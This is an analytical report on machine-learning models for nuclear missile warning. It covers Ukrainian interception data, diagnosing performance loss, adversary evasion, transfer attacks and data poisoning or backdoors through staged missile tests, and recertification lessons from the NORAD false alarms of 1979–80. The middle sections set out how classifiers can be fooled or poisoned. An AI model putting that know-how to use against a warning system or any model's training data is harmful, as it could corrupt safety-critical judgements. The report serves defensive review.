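Interception rates in 2026 rose and fell several times. The figures up to April come from the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, those for May and June from Welsch (2026), *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol XVIII*, and the July figure from the next issue, *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol XIX*. The last row comes from a Kyiv Post count that NV's *Ukraine intercepted only 8% of Russian ballistic missiles in recent months* (2026) reported in November.

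| Period in 2026 | Ballistic missiles intercepted |
|---|---|
| January | Nearly 40% |
| February | 30% |
| April | 17% |
| May | 26% |
| June | 41% |
| July | 28% |
| September to November | About 8% |

The autumn figure also covers hypersonic missiles, and it depends on an outside estimate of launches. Ukraine's air force reported 26 interceptions but not the number of launches, which a research group estimated at 331, according to UNIAN's *Українська ППО збила лише 8% російських балістичних ракет за три місяці*. The fall is probably real even if that estimate is poor, because with half as many launches the rate would still have been only 16%.

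Interception rates for single attacks varied more than the monthly averages. Ukraine reported shooting down two of 18 ballistic missiles on the night of 12 January, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's missile interception rate slides lower* (2026), and 14 of 18 in another attack, according to the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong's *Quan chức Ukraine nói hệ thống Patriot bắn hạ 14 tên lửa*.

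Most accounts from 2026 give a shortage of interceptors as the cause. Welsch reports that the interception rate in major attacks fell from 44% on 15 June to 17% on 2 July and zero on 6 July, and he takes this as a sign of shrinking stocks. *Ukraine now struggles to intercept ballistic missiles, data show*, a Bloomberg analysis in The Straits Times, found that improvements broadly coincided with announced Patriot deliveries. It adds that larger salvos may also have contributed, which gives some support to the explanation RUSI found least convincing.

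Shortages explain the repeated recoveries better than a permanent change to the missile would. Shortages may not be the whole cause, because Welsch also says Russia has made the final approach much steeper. UNIAN lists 28 PAC-3 interceptors that Ukraine should have received between September and November but did not. Even if each had destroyed a missile, the autumn interception rate would have risen only to 16%, so the delayed deliveries alone cannot explain the fall since June.

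None of this is visible in the overall figures. The Special Inspector General for Operation Atlantic Resolve (2026) reported that Ukraine stopped 88.1% of drones and missiles in the first quarter of 2026, up from 81.2% in the previous quarter. Ballistic missiles are only a small part of that total. In Welsch's July figures, they made up 2.3% of the weapons fired, so if Ukraine had intercepted none of them, the overall rate would have fallen only from 84.5% to 83.9%. In the same way, a warning centre that tracked one accuracy figure for all launches could miss a complete failure on a rare missile type.

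### A field with far more labels

Cybersecurity also faces opponents who keep changing their methods, but it has far more recorded attacks. *Understanding the Limits of Artificial Intelligence for Warfighters* (Steier, Van Hegewald and colleagues, 2024), a RAND report for the US Air Force, examined network intrusion detection and malware identification. It found that the datasets for both suffer from distribution shift, and that the recency of data matters as well as its quality. When only recent data are useful, developers have less to train on, which limits how well the model can perform.

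They recommend dataset segmentation tests, in which engineers divide the data, for example by date, and measure how performance changes between segments. From the results, engineers can estimate how fast performance decays and how long a system will last before it needs complete retraining. For example, if accuracy starts at 98% and drops by three points a year, a system that must stay above 92% will last two years. They also recommend the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test as an additional check.

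The method should work for short-range missiles in current wars, which provide enough flights to divide by month. It works poorly for intercontinental missiles, because discarding all but the last two years of data might leave engineers with no flights for some types. A decay rate also assumes fairly steady change, but a new missile can make a model out of date in one day.

### An order for the diagnosis

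If engineers retrain a model before ruling out a faulty sensor, the model will learn to treat the fault as normal, so it is safer to check causes outside the model first. Replaying old recordings through the current software is a quick preliminary check. If the results are the same as before, an update has not changed how the software handles those events, and the engineers can work through the possible causes in order.

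1. Check the sensors, clocks and data links. A fault usually affects every missile type that one sensor observes and leaves the other sensors' data unchanged. Engineers can look for it by observing stars, satellites or American launches whose details they know. The clock error at Dhahran belongs here, because it grew with the hours since the last restart, whatever missile was in the air.
2. Check the background. If accuracy is steady within each class but the overall rate has changed, the mix of launches has probably shifted. If false alarms cluster in one region or season, the cause may be new clutter, such as fires or sunlight on clouds.
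3. Check the opponent's tactics. Engineers should compare flights of the same missile type from old and new sites, on old and new paths, and in small and large salvos. If the model fails only under the new conditions, the missile itself may be unchanged.
4. Check the missile. If failures begin on a certain date even under familiar conditions, analysts should compare burn times, spectra and tracks with the library entry and look for photographs or wreckage. In Ukraine, wreckage could show whether more Iskanders now carry decoys.
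5. Suspect the model. If it fails on launches that closely match its training data, it may have learned from too few examples or come to rely on an accidental feature. Whether to retrain it is a separate decision, because changed software needs testing and approval.

Performance can fall for several reasons at once, as it may have in Ukraine with a shortage of interceptors and a steeper final approach by missiles. Outsiders cannot tell how much each contributed because Ukraine does not publish its interceptor stocks. Engineers at a warning centre would have a better chance of separating the causes, provided they had kept the raw recordings from before and after the fall in performance.

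## Judging whether an adversary could learn and exploit the training data

A warning model can also fail because an adversary exploits a weakness in it. In Ukraine, Russia can find out within hours whether its modified missiles got through. A government trying to deceive a nuclear warning model would get no such feedback and would normally never have seen the model, so it would have to rely on what it could learn from other sources.

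### What an adversary knows

An adversary knows its own missiles better than anyone else. It has measurements from all its flight tests, including those that foreign sensors missed, and it can simulate its missiles without guessing their design. It can also read the published research on plumes and sensors. It can estimate which parts of a test foreign sensors recorded, because large radars stay in one place and the ships and aircraft that collect signatures are hard to hide.

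Governments also disclose their assessments of missile tests. When South Korea announced that the missile tested in March 2022 was a Hwasong-15 and mentioned the shadows in the film, North Korea learned both the label and part of the reasoning behind it. A country can also compare published estimates of its missile's range with the true figure to find some of the analysts' mistakes, although the classified library may contain better estimates.

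*SoK* (Fenaux and Kerschbaum, 2024), a survey of attacks on image classifiers, divides an attacker's knowledge into four categories. The entries below are inferences from applying those categories to a warning model.

| Category | What an adversary probably has | What it normally lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Published research on similar models | The model itself, its thresholds and its outputs |
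| Data | Its own flight records and public launch lists | The defender's recordings, labels and simulated flights |
| Training | Standard published methods | The weight given to each source, and the dates of retraining |
| Defences | Public doctrine, such as dual phenomenology | The checks that engineers run on new data |

Fenaux and Kerschbaum found that knowing the model helps an attacker most, but knowing the training data or training process can largely make up for not knowing the model. The signature library and the simulated flights therefore need as much protection as the model. A spy or a breach at a contractor could give an adversary anything in the last column.

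### Three aims

*The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) distinguishes attacks on a model's training from attacks on its use, and attacks that get hostile inputs accepted from attacks that get harmless inputs rejected. For missile warning, these distinctions suggest three aims an adversary might have.

| Aim | Knowledge needed | Cost to the adversary | Physical limits |
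|---|---|---|---|
| Make an attack look harmless | What the model accepts as harmless, for every type of sensor | Payload, range or accuracy, plus extra test flights | Boosters release great heat, and warheads have to travel to their targets |
| Make a harmless event look like an attack | What raises an alert and how operators check it | Rockets, and the risk of provoking a real strike | Continued tracking soon shows where an object is going |
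| Bias future training through staged tests | Which flights the defender records, and roughly when it retrains | Missiles, places on the test schedule and possibly years of waiting | The missile must really be able to make the flight |

A large attack is hard to disguise because it gives the defender many chances to recognise it, but a flaw that lets one missile through might let the rest through as well, since the same model assesses them all. If the results were independent, a disguise that worked on each missile with a probability of 90% would work on all 50 missiles in an attack only about 0.5% of the time. A shared flaw could make that outcome much more likely. Radar is a better safeguard than the number of missiles, provided its software does not have the same flaw.

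A contrived false alarm achieves little if operators recognize it as false within minutes, but a series of them could make operators distrust the system. War on the Rocks' *Bolt Out of the Blue*, a 2018 commentary, warns that operators will hesitate to declare an emergency if an enemy has misled them with contrived false alarms before. Suppose a real attack is expected once in 1,000 years and the model raises one false alert a year. The odds that an alert is real are then 1 to 1,000. If an adversary contrives nine more false alerts a year, the odds fall to 1 to 10,000, and operators would be right to want more proof each time.

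Engineers might respond by requiring more sensors to agree before the system reports anything, but the system would then miss more real events. If two sensors each detect 90% of real events and their misses are independent, a system that requires both to agree detects 81% of events, compared with 99% for one that accepts a report from either. Insiders call this problem "the silent sensor syndrome" in the separate network that detects nuclear explosions, according to War on the Rocks.

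Barreno and colleagues illustrate the third aim with email. A spammer sends harmless messages containing the words of a planned advertisement, so that the spam filter learns to accept those words. This works only if the filter retrains on the messages before the advertisement arrives. An adversary staging missile tests would likewise need the detection model to retrain on them before the attack, and the tests would be far fewer and more expensive than emails.

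### Classification as a game

Dalvi and his co-authors gave the contest between a classifier and its adversary a formal theory. In Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, the adversary can change a hostile input x into x′ at a cost W(x, x′). It finds the cheapest change that makes the classifier accept the input, and makes that change only if

W(x, x′) < U(accepted) − U(caught),

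where U is the value of each outcome to the adversary. For example, if a disguise costs a missile 30% of its payload and the attacker thinks a few minutes of confusion are worth only 20%, it will leave the missile alone.

The classifier can allow for this. When it receives x′, it adds up the probabilities of all the hostile inputs that the adversary would have sent as x′, including any that needed no change:

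P_A(x′ | hostile) = Σ P(x | hostile).

An input that looks harmless but would make a cheap disguise therefore becomes more suspicious.

Dalvi and colleagues tested spam filters on 481 spam messages mixed with 2,412 legitimate ones. An ordinary filter missed 94 of the spam messages. When the spammer could add up to 20 words to each message, the ordinary filter missed all 481, while a filter that allowed for the added words missed 93. When the spammer could only replace words with synonyms, the ordinary filter missed 408, and a filter that allowed for the replacements missed 164.

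These results depend on both sides knowing everything relevant about each other, including the costs. A spammer can also add words at almost no cost, whereas changing a missile costs money and reduces its performance. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio, 2016) studies this trade-off, in which an attacker who adapts to the classifier may make the attack less effective.

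The theory also explains why ordinary drift monitoring is not enough. Dalvi and colleagues point out that methods for handling data that varies over time do not account for changes that depend on the classifier. When they let a spammer and a spam filter respond to each other repeatedly, the two never reached a stable state. The spammer's best words stopped working after the filter retrained on the latest messages, then became useful again a round later. In the same way, an old disguise might start working again if engineers retrained a warning model only on recent launches.

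In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek called it unrealistic to assume that an attacker has perfect knowledge of a classifier, and asked how one could learn enough to attack it. They developed efficient methods for certain simple classifiers and tested them on spam filters. A spammer can send thousands of test messages to an account and see which ones arrive, but a government that launches a missile does not see how a foreign model classified it.

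### Whether attacks transfer between models

An attacker who cannot reach the defender's model can train a substitute and find inputs that fool it, hoping they will also fool the real model. Researchers call this transfer. In *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2025) consider it the most realistic threat of its kind, because the attacker needs training data but no access to the model, and needs only one attempt to fool it.

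The most relevant radar study comes mainly from China's National University of Defense Technology. In *Towards Assessing the Synthetic-to-Measured Adversarial Vulnerability of SAR ATR*, Peng, Peng and colleagues (2024) studied attacks on classifiers that identify targets in radar images. When the attacker's substitute model was trained on the same kind of measured images as the defender's models, the best attack succeeded about 80% of the time, averaged over 11 models. When the attacker had only simulated images, success fell to about 40%. Peng and colleagues also describe a way to narrow this gap without access to the measured data.

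The second case is closer to missile warning, because an adversary can simulate its own missiles accurately but does not have the defender's recordings. The case suggests that keeping the recordings secret reduces the danger but does not remove it.

Other radar studies make different assumptions. *SRAW-Attack* (2026) assumes the attacker has the complete model and reports success rates for standard attacks on images of military vehicles. *SAIPAS* (2025) simulates physical changes to the scene around a target instead of altering the finished image. *Concealed Electronic Countermeasures of Radar Signal with Adversarial Examples* (2023) attacks software that recognises radar signals.

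| Study | What the attacker has | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| *SRAW-Attack* | The defender's model | 70–73% on average for three standard attacks |
| Peng and colleagues | Measured images like the defender's | About 80% |
| Peng and colleagues | Simulated images only | About 40% |
| *SAIPAS* | A substitute model | 77% for one pair of models, with drops for other substitutes |
| *Concealed Electronic Countermeasures of Radar Signal with Adversarial Examples* | A substitute model | Over 60% on average for the best two methods |

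The rates are not comparable between studies because the studies use different data and allow different amounts of change. None of them tests a warning model. Most alter a digital image or signal directly, but a missile's designers cannot set each measurement a satellite records, and cloud and viewing angle will also change those measurements. *Robustness of Deep Neural Networks for Micro-Doppler Radar Classification* (2024) notes that researchers have paid little attention to the robustness of classifiers that use a target's small movements, as some experimental models do to recognise warheads. There seems to be no public test of transfer between classifiers of missile plumes.

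In a much larger experiment on another subject, the attacks' success rate depended heavily on how the researchers counted. Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026), in *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, tested attacks between 60 models that detect faked images of faces. Averaged over all substitutes, the attacks succeeded 7% of the time with one method and 20% with another. The rate rose to 64% when the team counted a success if any eligible substitute produced an image that fooled the target, even though the team had excluded substitutes that shared the target's network design or its full set of faked training images.

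An attacker with one attempt would not know which of those images to use, so the averages are a better guide to that attacker's chances. The 64% shows how vulnerable the detectors would be to an attacker who could choose well. Mamede and colleagues also found that sharing training data raised the second method's success rate by about 19 percentage points. A warning centre that runs a backup model trained on the same library should therefore expect some inputs to fool both models.

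Keeping defences secret can also help. Fenaux and colleagues ran nine attacks on 181 image models, some of which had been hardened against such attacks. Attackers did better when the substitute model they used to prepare the attack matched the target, with both hardened or both ordinary. Against ordinary models, using a hardened substitute reduced the damage by at least 49 percentage points on average in one set of images and 25 in another. Against hardened models, using an ordinary substitute reduced it much less, in some cases by only two to five points. Secrecy therefore protected ordinary models most, and they would lose the most protection if the secret leaked.

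### Whether an adversary could poison the library

Poisoning means corrupting the data from which a model learns. In the usual experiment, an attacker adds a small pattern to some training images and changes their labels. The trained model works normally until an image contains the pattern, and then it outputs the label the attacker chose. *AI Security for Geoscience and Remote Sensing* (2022) describes such attacks on classifiers of satellite images, and *Backdoor Attacks for Remote Sensing Data with Wavelet Transform* (2022) describes the same basic method. According to the survey *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* (2022), such an attack requires virtually no knowledge of the target model.

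A government that stages a missile test does not need to know another country's detection model to influence its training data, but it cannot choose the test's label, which an analyst in that country assigns. Barreno and colleagues accept that careful hand labelling can sometimes prevent an attacker from controlling the labels. A false announcement about the test might still influence the analyst.

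Experiments in which the poisoned examples keep their correct labels are therefore a closer comparison. *NT-ML* (2025) finds such attacks harder to notice but less successful. *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* (2025) varied the poisoned share of the training data from 0.5 to 10%. The attack's success rate rose from zero to about 60% on hate speech data, while on film reviews it was already close to 100% with 1 or 2% of the data poisoned. Accuracy on normal text stayed at about 90% throughout, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the attack. However, someone inspecting the data would be more likely to notice a larger poisoned share.

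Small libraries are more exposed to data poisoning because each staged flight makes up a larger share of the data. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) tests poisoned shares of 5, 10 and 20%. In a library entry with 20 flights, one staged flight is 5%. No public study seems to have tested poisoning on a missile classifier, so the effect of a few staged flights on a real one is unknown.

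### Fifteen normal flights and five staged ones

A calculation with a single feature shows how staged flights could distort a library entry. Suppose the library holds 15 normal flights of a missile, each with a burn of about 170 seconds. The owner then stages five flights with burns of about 200 seconds. The mean becomes

(15 × 170 + 5 × 200) / 20 = 177.5 seconds.

Suppose burn times within each group have a standard deviation of 5 seconds. If engineers move the entry's mean to 177.5 seconds and keep that spread, the likelihood of a normal 170-second flight falls to about a third of its previous value. If they instead recalculate the spread from all 20 flights, it grows to about 14 seconds, and the likelihood falls by about the same amount. The model would probably still recognise the missile, but with much less confidence.

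Robust statistics limit how far a minority of the data can move an estimate. A method's breakdown point is the share of bad data needed to push its result arbitrarily far. One sufficiently extreme value can do this to the mean, although physics limits how extreme a burn time can be. The median does not break down until about half the data are bad. Here the median would stay near 170 seconds, and the owner would need at least 15 staged flights to move it far.

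Engineers could also weight each flight by how and where it was recorded and what independent evidence supports the recording. If each staged flight counted a fifth as much as a normal one, the mean would be 171.9 seconds.

| Method | Estimated burn time |
|---|---|
| Ordinary mean | 177.5 s |
| Mean after dropping the highest and lowest tenth | 175.6 s |
| Mean with staged flights weighted at one-fifth | 171.9 s |
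| Median | 170 s |

A weakness of provenance weights is that a staged flight may have excellent provenance, because every sensor would record it correctly. Analysts could exclude staged flights if they knew which ones the owner had staged.

Both methods could also discard a real new variant. If the five flights were genuine tests of an improved missile, an entry centred on the median with a spread of 5 seconds would make a 200-second burn about 66 million times less likely than a 170-second one. The model would then almost never recognise the missile's newest version.

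Keeping two versions in the entry, as analysts could have done for the Taepodong-1, is safer. If the 170-second version has a weight of three-quarters and the 200-second version one-quarter, a normal flight keeps 75% of its original likelihood instead of a third, and the model can still recognise a 200-second burn. This protects the measurements, but it cannot correct a wrong label. If analysts had filed the five flights as harmless research launches, the model would learn that mistake whichever average the engineers used.

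Barreno and colleagues tested a more general filter. It trains a classifier with and without each new example, tests both versions on examples with known labels, and rejects the new example if adding it significantly lowers accuracy. The filter caught every email in a broad attack on a spam classifier but was much less effective against attacks aimed at one message. It also rejected about 3% of the legitimate emails. Losing that share of valid data would be a serious problem for a missile library, and if the known examples all came from older missiles, the filter might reject data from a new missile's first flights because it did not match them.

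### Whether a government would try

There is no well-known public case of a state deceiving or poisoning a missile warning model, and War on the Rocks gives no example of the contrived false alarms it warns about. As with staged tests, the lack of a known case is only weak evidence that nobody has tried.

The lack of feedback is a stronger reason for doubt. To be 95% confident that a disguise works at least 90% of the time, an adversary would have to see it succeed about 29 times without a failure. Small samples limit what the adversary can learn about the model, just as they limit what the defender can learn about a missile. The adversary also doesn't learn whether each attempt worked, although some information will leak through official statements or visible changes in alert. Barreno and colleagues say that a defender cannot remove all feedback, but can make an adversary work harder by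 limiting it.

Governments also have reason to fear causing a false alarm. A country whose nuclear forces are vulnerable to a first strike would take an enormous risk by persuading a nuclear-armed rival that an attack had begun. This argument is weaker for small false alarms that reduce trust without suggesting a major attack, and it does not apply to hiding a real attack.

A cautious government seems unlikely to rely on deceiving a secret model with a single, precisely designed attempt. Staging missile tests to distort the training data seems more feasible, because a few flights can shift an entry that has few examples, and the adversary needs no access to the model. But such tests are slow, and the adversary could not check whether they had worked.

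None of this makes a weak model safe, because defenders can be wrong to trust it even if no adversary knows its flaws. If engineers trust a model because nobody has attacked it, an ordinary new missile could accidentally expose a flaw that an adversary could have exploited. A government that mistakenly believed it could hide an attack might also be more willing to launch one, even if the warning system would have recognised it at once.

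### What a reviewer should demand

A reviewer can ask engineers how much the model's security against exploitation depends on secrecy and how much influence any one country has over the training data, but cannot ask them to prove that no adversary could exploit the model.

- The engineers should state what they assume an adversary knows about the model, data, training and defences. They should then test the model as if each assumption had failed, including a test by an internal team with full access.
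- They should report both the average success of simulated attacks and the best result from many attempts. They should also separate changes that a real missile could make from changes that are possible only in a digital file.
- They should retrain the model without each country's test flights, one country at a time, and without each of the main sources of simulated data. A large change in the results shows where a few flights or one mistaken assumption has too much influence.
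- If a label rests mainly on the owner's announcement, the model should not treat it as certain.
- When a filter or an analyst rejects a flight, the library should keep the recording and the reason. Analysts should look at it again if the same pattern returns, since it may be a real variant.
- The reviewer should check how much training data the infrared and radar models share, and test whether inputs that fool one also fool the other after conversion to the second sensor's measurements.
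- No software should raise its own alert threshold after a run of false alarms. People should first look for a common cause, including a deliberate one, and measure how many simulated attacks the higher threshold would miss.

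## Deciding when to retrain and what must be recertified

Engineers cannot immediately replace a warning model that has fallen behind. Changed software must first be recertified, which means it is formally tested and approved before operators may use it in the warning system. New missiles keep appearing during this process, so there is reason to hurry, but mainly because a fault in the live system can look like a nuclear attack, as it did at NORAD in 1979 and 1980, recertification should not be rushed.

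### Who approves a change

SI 534-16, Strategic Command's 2011 instruction, makes one office responsible for "strict control" of the warning system's design and procedures. According to Hayes, the office works through configuration control boards, which must approve changes to equipment or software beforehand, and operations review boards, which investigate failures. Hartinger (1980), then NORAD's commander, compared the review boards to those that investigate aircraft accidents. Another part of Strategic Command, J65, certifies the infrared satellites' data for theatre and strategic warning. A model that uses data from a new kind of satellite would therefore probably need approval for both the data and the software.

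The Joint Chiefs of Staff (2007) set a broader rule that improvements to the whole nuclear command system should come through "proven technology" and keep attack warning timely. It is hard to say what would make a learned model "proven" when no such model has ever been tested in a nuclear missile attack.

American policy on AI and nuclear weapons is mostly about human control. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review promised to keep a human in the loop for "informing and executing" a president's nuclear decisions, and General Cotton repeated that promise in 2025. In the defence authorisation act for 2025, Congress declared that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the need for human action to carry out a president's nuclear decision. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, 3000.09, deals more with testing and requires developers to retest a weapon after software changes.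 But it doesn't seem to cover a warning network, which selects no targets and fires nothing.

| Rule or policy | Does it cover warning software? |
|---|---|
| SI 534-16 | Yes, through control of design, procedures and data |
| Joint Chiefs' 2007 instruction | Yes, as part of nuclear command and control |
| 2022 Nuclear Posture Review | Yes, if "informing" includes warning, but it sets no tests |
| Defence authorisation act for 2025 | Only indirectly, since it concentrates on weapons, orders and their execution |
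| Directive 3000.09 | Apparently not, because it applies to weapons |

None of the policies on human control sets a test that a warning model must pass. An officer can have full control over a decision and still be misled by a wrong label displayed with high confidence. No public rule appears to settle whether a retrained model counts as new software, a new system or just new data, and that classification could determine how much testing the model gets.

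The closest thing to an answer is a proposal, *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025). Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, most of whom work in the Pentagon's AI office, argue that military testing was developed for software that behaves the same way every time and can be inadequate for learned models. They want developers to state what a system will achieve and which risks remain, and to support each claim with evidence. Approval would depend on continued monitoring and on retesting, either at intervals or after a significant event. For a warning model, the first flight of a new missile could be such an event. The framework is not binding and leaves developers to choose most of the tests.

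### The alarms of 1979 and 1980

On 9 November 1979, warning displays at NORAD, the Pentagon and Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles, showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Ten fighters and the president's airborne command post took off, the command post without him aboard. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, was about to telephone President Carter when he learned that other warning systems had detected nothing.

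The attack was a simulation that NORAD had been using to test its new 427M computer system, and the simulated data had somehow reached the live displays. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong exercise tape, but the archive calls this a distortion. Investigators spent four months on the case without reproducing the exact failure, and Hartinger left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

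The Air Force then paid $16 million for a separate test centre with a working equivalent of the 427M system, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a review by Congress's auditors at the GAO. This was a good remedy because it didn't depend on knowing the cause. Simulated attacks are much less likely to reach the live displays if nobody runs tests on the live computers.

The second alarm came from a worn-out chip that cost 46 cents. At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, Strategic Air Command's display showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States, and eighteen seconds later it showed more. Bomber crews started their engines, although NORAD's own staff saw no sign of an attack. The fullest account is *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, by Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980). NORAD continuously sent the other command posts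 a test message to check the lines. The message had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The chip replaced some of those zeros with twos at random.

Officers at all the command posts worked out within minutes that the data were false. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no sensible pattern, and different command posts were seeing different attacks.

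Three days later, NORAD ran the live system in the same configuration to find the fault. The test reproduced the fault and sent the false attack warning to the command posts again, and bomber crews started their engines a second time. The diagnosis was still incomplete, because NORAD had been unable to make the suspect chip itself fail again, as Defense Secretary Harold Brown told Carter.

NORAD changed the line-check message so it no longer looked like a warning, and added software to compare each outgoing message with the input data. It also gave its command post a display of the messages it was sending to the other command posts, which it couldn't see before. Strategic Air Command told its duty officer that, under most conditions, he should compare NORAD's reports with data direct from the sensors before alerting the bombers.

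The faulty chip behind NORAD's false alarms in June 1980 was in the communications equipment, after the computers that analysed the sensor data, so even a perfect classifier would not have prevented them. Recertification therefore has to cover the whole path a report takes to the screen where it is displayed. NORAD also had no baseline error rate for comparison, because it had not recorded false data from its own equipment before June 1980, though its spokesmen thought this happened two or three times a year.

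### How retraining can damage a model

Falcone, the naval officer whose thesis proposed using machine learning to catch false positives, writes that a learning system becomes more reliable as it interacts more with its environment. This is reasonable to expect on average, but it may not hold for every missile type.

One reason is that old and new missiles can overlap in the feature the model uses. Suppose again that a model sorts missiles by burn time, with the boundary at 230 seconds. Solid-fuelled missiles burn for about 170 seconds and liquid-fuelled ones for about 289, with a standard deviation of 10 seconds within each type. Then a new liquid-fuelled missile appears that burns for about 200 seconds. The old model would label 99.9% of its flights as solid-fuelled. Engineers move the boundary to 185 seconds, which cuts that error to 7%. But the model now mislabels 7% of the old solid-fuelled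 missiles, up from almost none. The two missiles' burn times are too similar, so only another feature can separate them properly.

The other reason is catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses some of what it had learned when it is trained on new examples. The network stores what it knows about every missile type in one shared set of numbers, called weights. Each training step adjusts the weights to reduce the error on that step's examples. If those examples are all of a new missile, the same adjustment can make the network worse at recognising old ones. Engineers can reduce forgetting by mixing old recordings into the new training data, or by penalising changes to the weights that matter most for older types. Neither method guarantees that the network will recognise every old type as well as before.

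An average score can hide a loss of accuracy on one type of missile. In this invented test, retraining raises overall accuracy but makes the model much worse at recognising an older intercontinental missile.

| Launches in the test | Number | Correct before retraining | Correct after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common types | 900 | 882 | 882 |
| Older intercontinental missile | 50 | 45 | 30 |
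| New missile | 50 | 5 | 45 |
| All | 1,000 | 932 (93.2%) | 957 (95.7%) |

The update raised the miss rate for the older missile from 10% to 40%. If a country still has hundreds of these missiles in silos, the update could easily do more harm than good.

### Five ways to respond

Retraining is only one response to a model that has fallen behind, and it requires the most testing.

| Option | What it repairs | What engineers must retest | How it fails |
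|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the model frozen | Nothing | Its accuracy on current launches | New types accumulate, and the certificate describes a world that has changed |
| Add library entries but keep the model fixed | Missing types that the model's existing features can distinguish | The new type and all types that resemble it | The features may not separate the new type, or old missiles may match its entry |
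| Adjust thresholds or class frequencies | A changed mix of launches, or a poor balance between misses and false alarms | Misses and false alarms for every type | Reducing one error usually increases the other, and new types still have no label |
| Retrain fully | Features, boundaries and labels | Everything | Old types may get worse, and wrong labels or simulations can affect the whole model |
| Run a new model in parallel without authority | Nothing at first, but it supplies evidence | Its isolation from live displays, then everything before it takes over | Harmless launches cannot show how it would handle an attack |

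The second option works only if the model compares launches with a library of stored examples. Such a model reduces each recording to a short list of features, then looks for the entry with the closest list. Engineers can add a missile by adding an entry, without changing the model's weights. The model therefore doesn't forget older missiles, but it may still confuse the new one with them. Engineers can check for this by running recordings of the new missile through the fixed model. If its features form a separate group, a new entry should be enough. If they fall among those of an older missile, the model needs better features, which normally means retraining.

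Changing a threshold may alter only a single number, but it can affect the model's output for every launch. A threshold that cuts false alarms from a new space rocket might also suppress the first reports of a dim missile, so engineers have to retest the model on both.

A parallel model receives the same live data as the approved one, but its answers go only to engineers. This is useful because the two models face the same clouds, rockets and wars. Suppose that over 5,000 launches they disagree on 40, and later analysis shows that the new model was right in 28 cases and the old one in 12. If neither were better, the cases should split about evenly. The usual test gives

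z = (28 − 12) / √40 ≈ 2.5,

and a split at least this uneven would arise by chance only about once in 90 trials. The new model is probably better overall. Engineers should still examine the 12 launches it got wrong, because they might all involve the same missile.

Even a perfect record over those 5,000 launches would show only that the false-alarm rate is probably below 0.06%, and nothing about missed attacks. Officers who can see a parallel model's answers may also start to rely on them before anyone has approved the model. The 1979 alarm is a reason to physically separate the test system, so that live data can enter it but its output cannot reach the operators' screens.

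### Radar threat files and medical software

Combat aircraft carry receivers that warn pilots of enemy radars. The receiver compares each signal with a threat file, a list of the frequencies, pulse patterns and other settings of known radars. When a new radar appears, specialists can add it to the file and test the result on the ground, usually without altering the receiver's main software. Updating the threat file is the closest military equivalent to adding library entries while keeping the model fixed.

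The comparison has limits. Radars transmit often, so collectors can record the same one many times, whereas a long-range missile may fly only three times a year. A specialist can read an entry in a threat file and see why it matched, but may be unable to interpret the features a neural network has learned. Pilots may notice an error in a threat file within their next few flights, but a warning centre might never discover that its model would have missed an attack.

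The US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices, lets a company that makes AI software submit a predetermined change control plan with its product. The plan describes the changes the company expects to make, how it will develop and test them, and what risks they carry. If the regulator authorises the plan, the company can make those changes later without a new application, but any other change goes back for review.

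A configuration control board could likewise agree in advance that engineers may add an entry for a new ballistic missile if they have recordings from both satellites and radars, and if no older type's miss rate rises by more than a set amount. A new kind of sensor, a new network or a new class such as "orbital weapon" would still need full review.

But there is better evidence for testing medical software. A company updating a program that reads scans can test it on scans from thousands of patients whose diagnoses doctors have confirmed, then release it to a few hospitals first. It also doesn't have to account for an enemy trying to deceive the program. Errors tend to harm patients one at a time, while a single flaw in a warning model could affect its assessment of every missile in an attack. So the board could approve a plan for changes in advance, as medical regulators do, but it should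 allow a much narrower range of changes.

### How many types are always missing

A simple calculation shows what slow approval costs. If new types appear at a steady rate, the average number missing from the approved model is

missing types = new types per year × average delay in years.

Suppose two new types appear each year. Analysts need six months to collect and label the data for each. Engineers prepare an update once a year, so a newly labelled type waits six months on average for the next one. Certification takes 18 months. The average total delay is 30 months, or 2.5 years, so the model lacks five types on average.

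| Schedule | Collection and labelling | Average wait for an update | Certification | Types missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual updates, slow certification | 6 months | 6 months | 18 months | 5 |
| Quarterly updates, slow certification | 6 months | 1.5 months | 18 months | 4.25 |
| Annual updates, fast certification | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months | 3 |
| Quarterly updates, fast certification | 6 months | 1.5 months | 6 months | 2.25 |

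These inputs are illustrative, because no government publishes the real ones. The best historical comparison is with whole computer systems, which are much larger projects than a model update. NORAD's standard schedule for replacing one was 64 months, including six for final testing. According to GAO's figures, the 427M system was on track to take 155 months, including 26 for final testing. If certification in the first row took 26 months, more than six types would be missing.

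Updating more often helps little, because it shortens the wait between updates but not the time certification takes. It also puts more versions under review at once. With quarterly updates and 18 months of certification, examiners would have six, each probably built on the one before. If they rejected the first, engineers might have to redo the other five.

Each release also brings some risk. If every one has a 1% chance of a serious new fault, the chance of at least one fault in a year rises from 1% with annual releases to

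1 − 0.99⁴ ≈ 3.9%

with four. Over ten years, it rises from about 10% to 33%. This assumes that a small update is as risky as a large one. If a release with a quarter of the changes had a quarter of the risk, four a year would be no more dangerous than one. The truth probably lies between the two, since some faults come from the new data and others from the act of installing anything at all.

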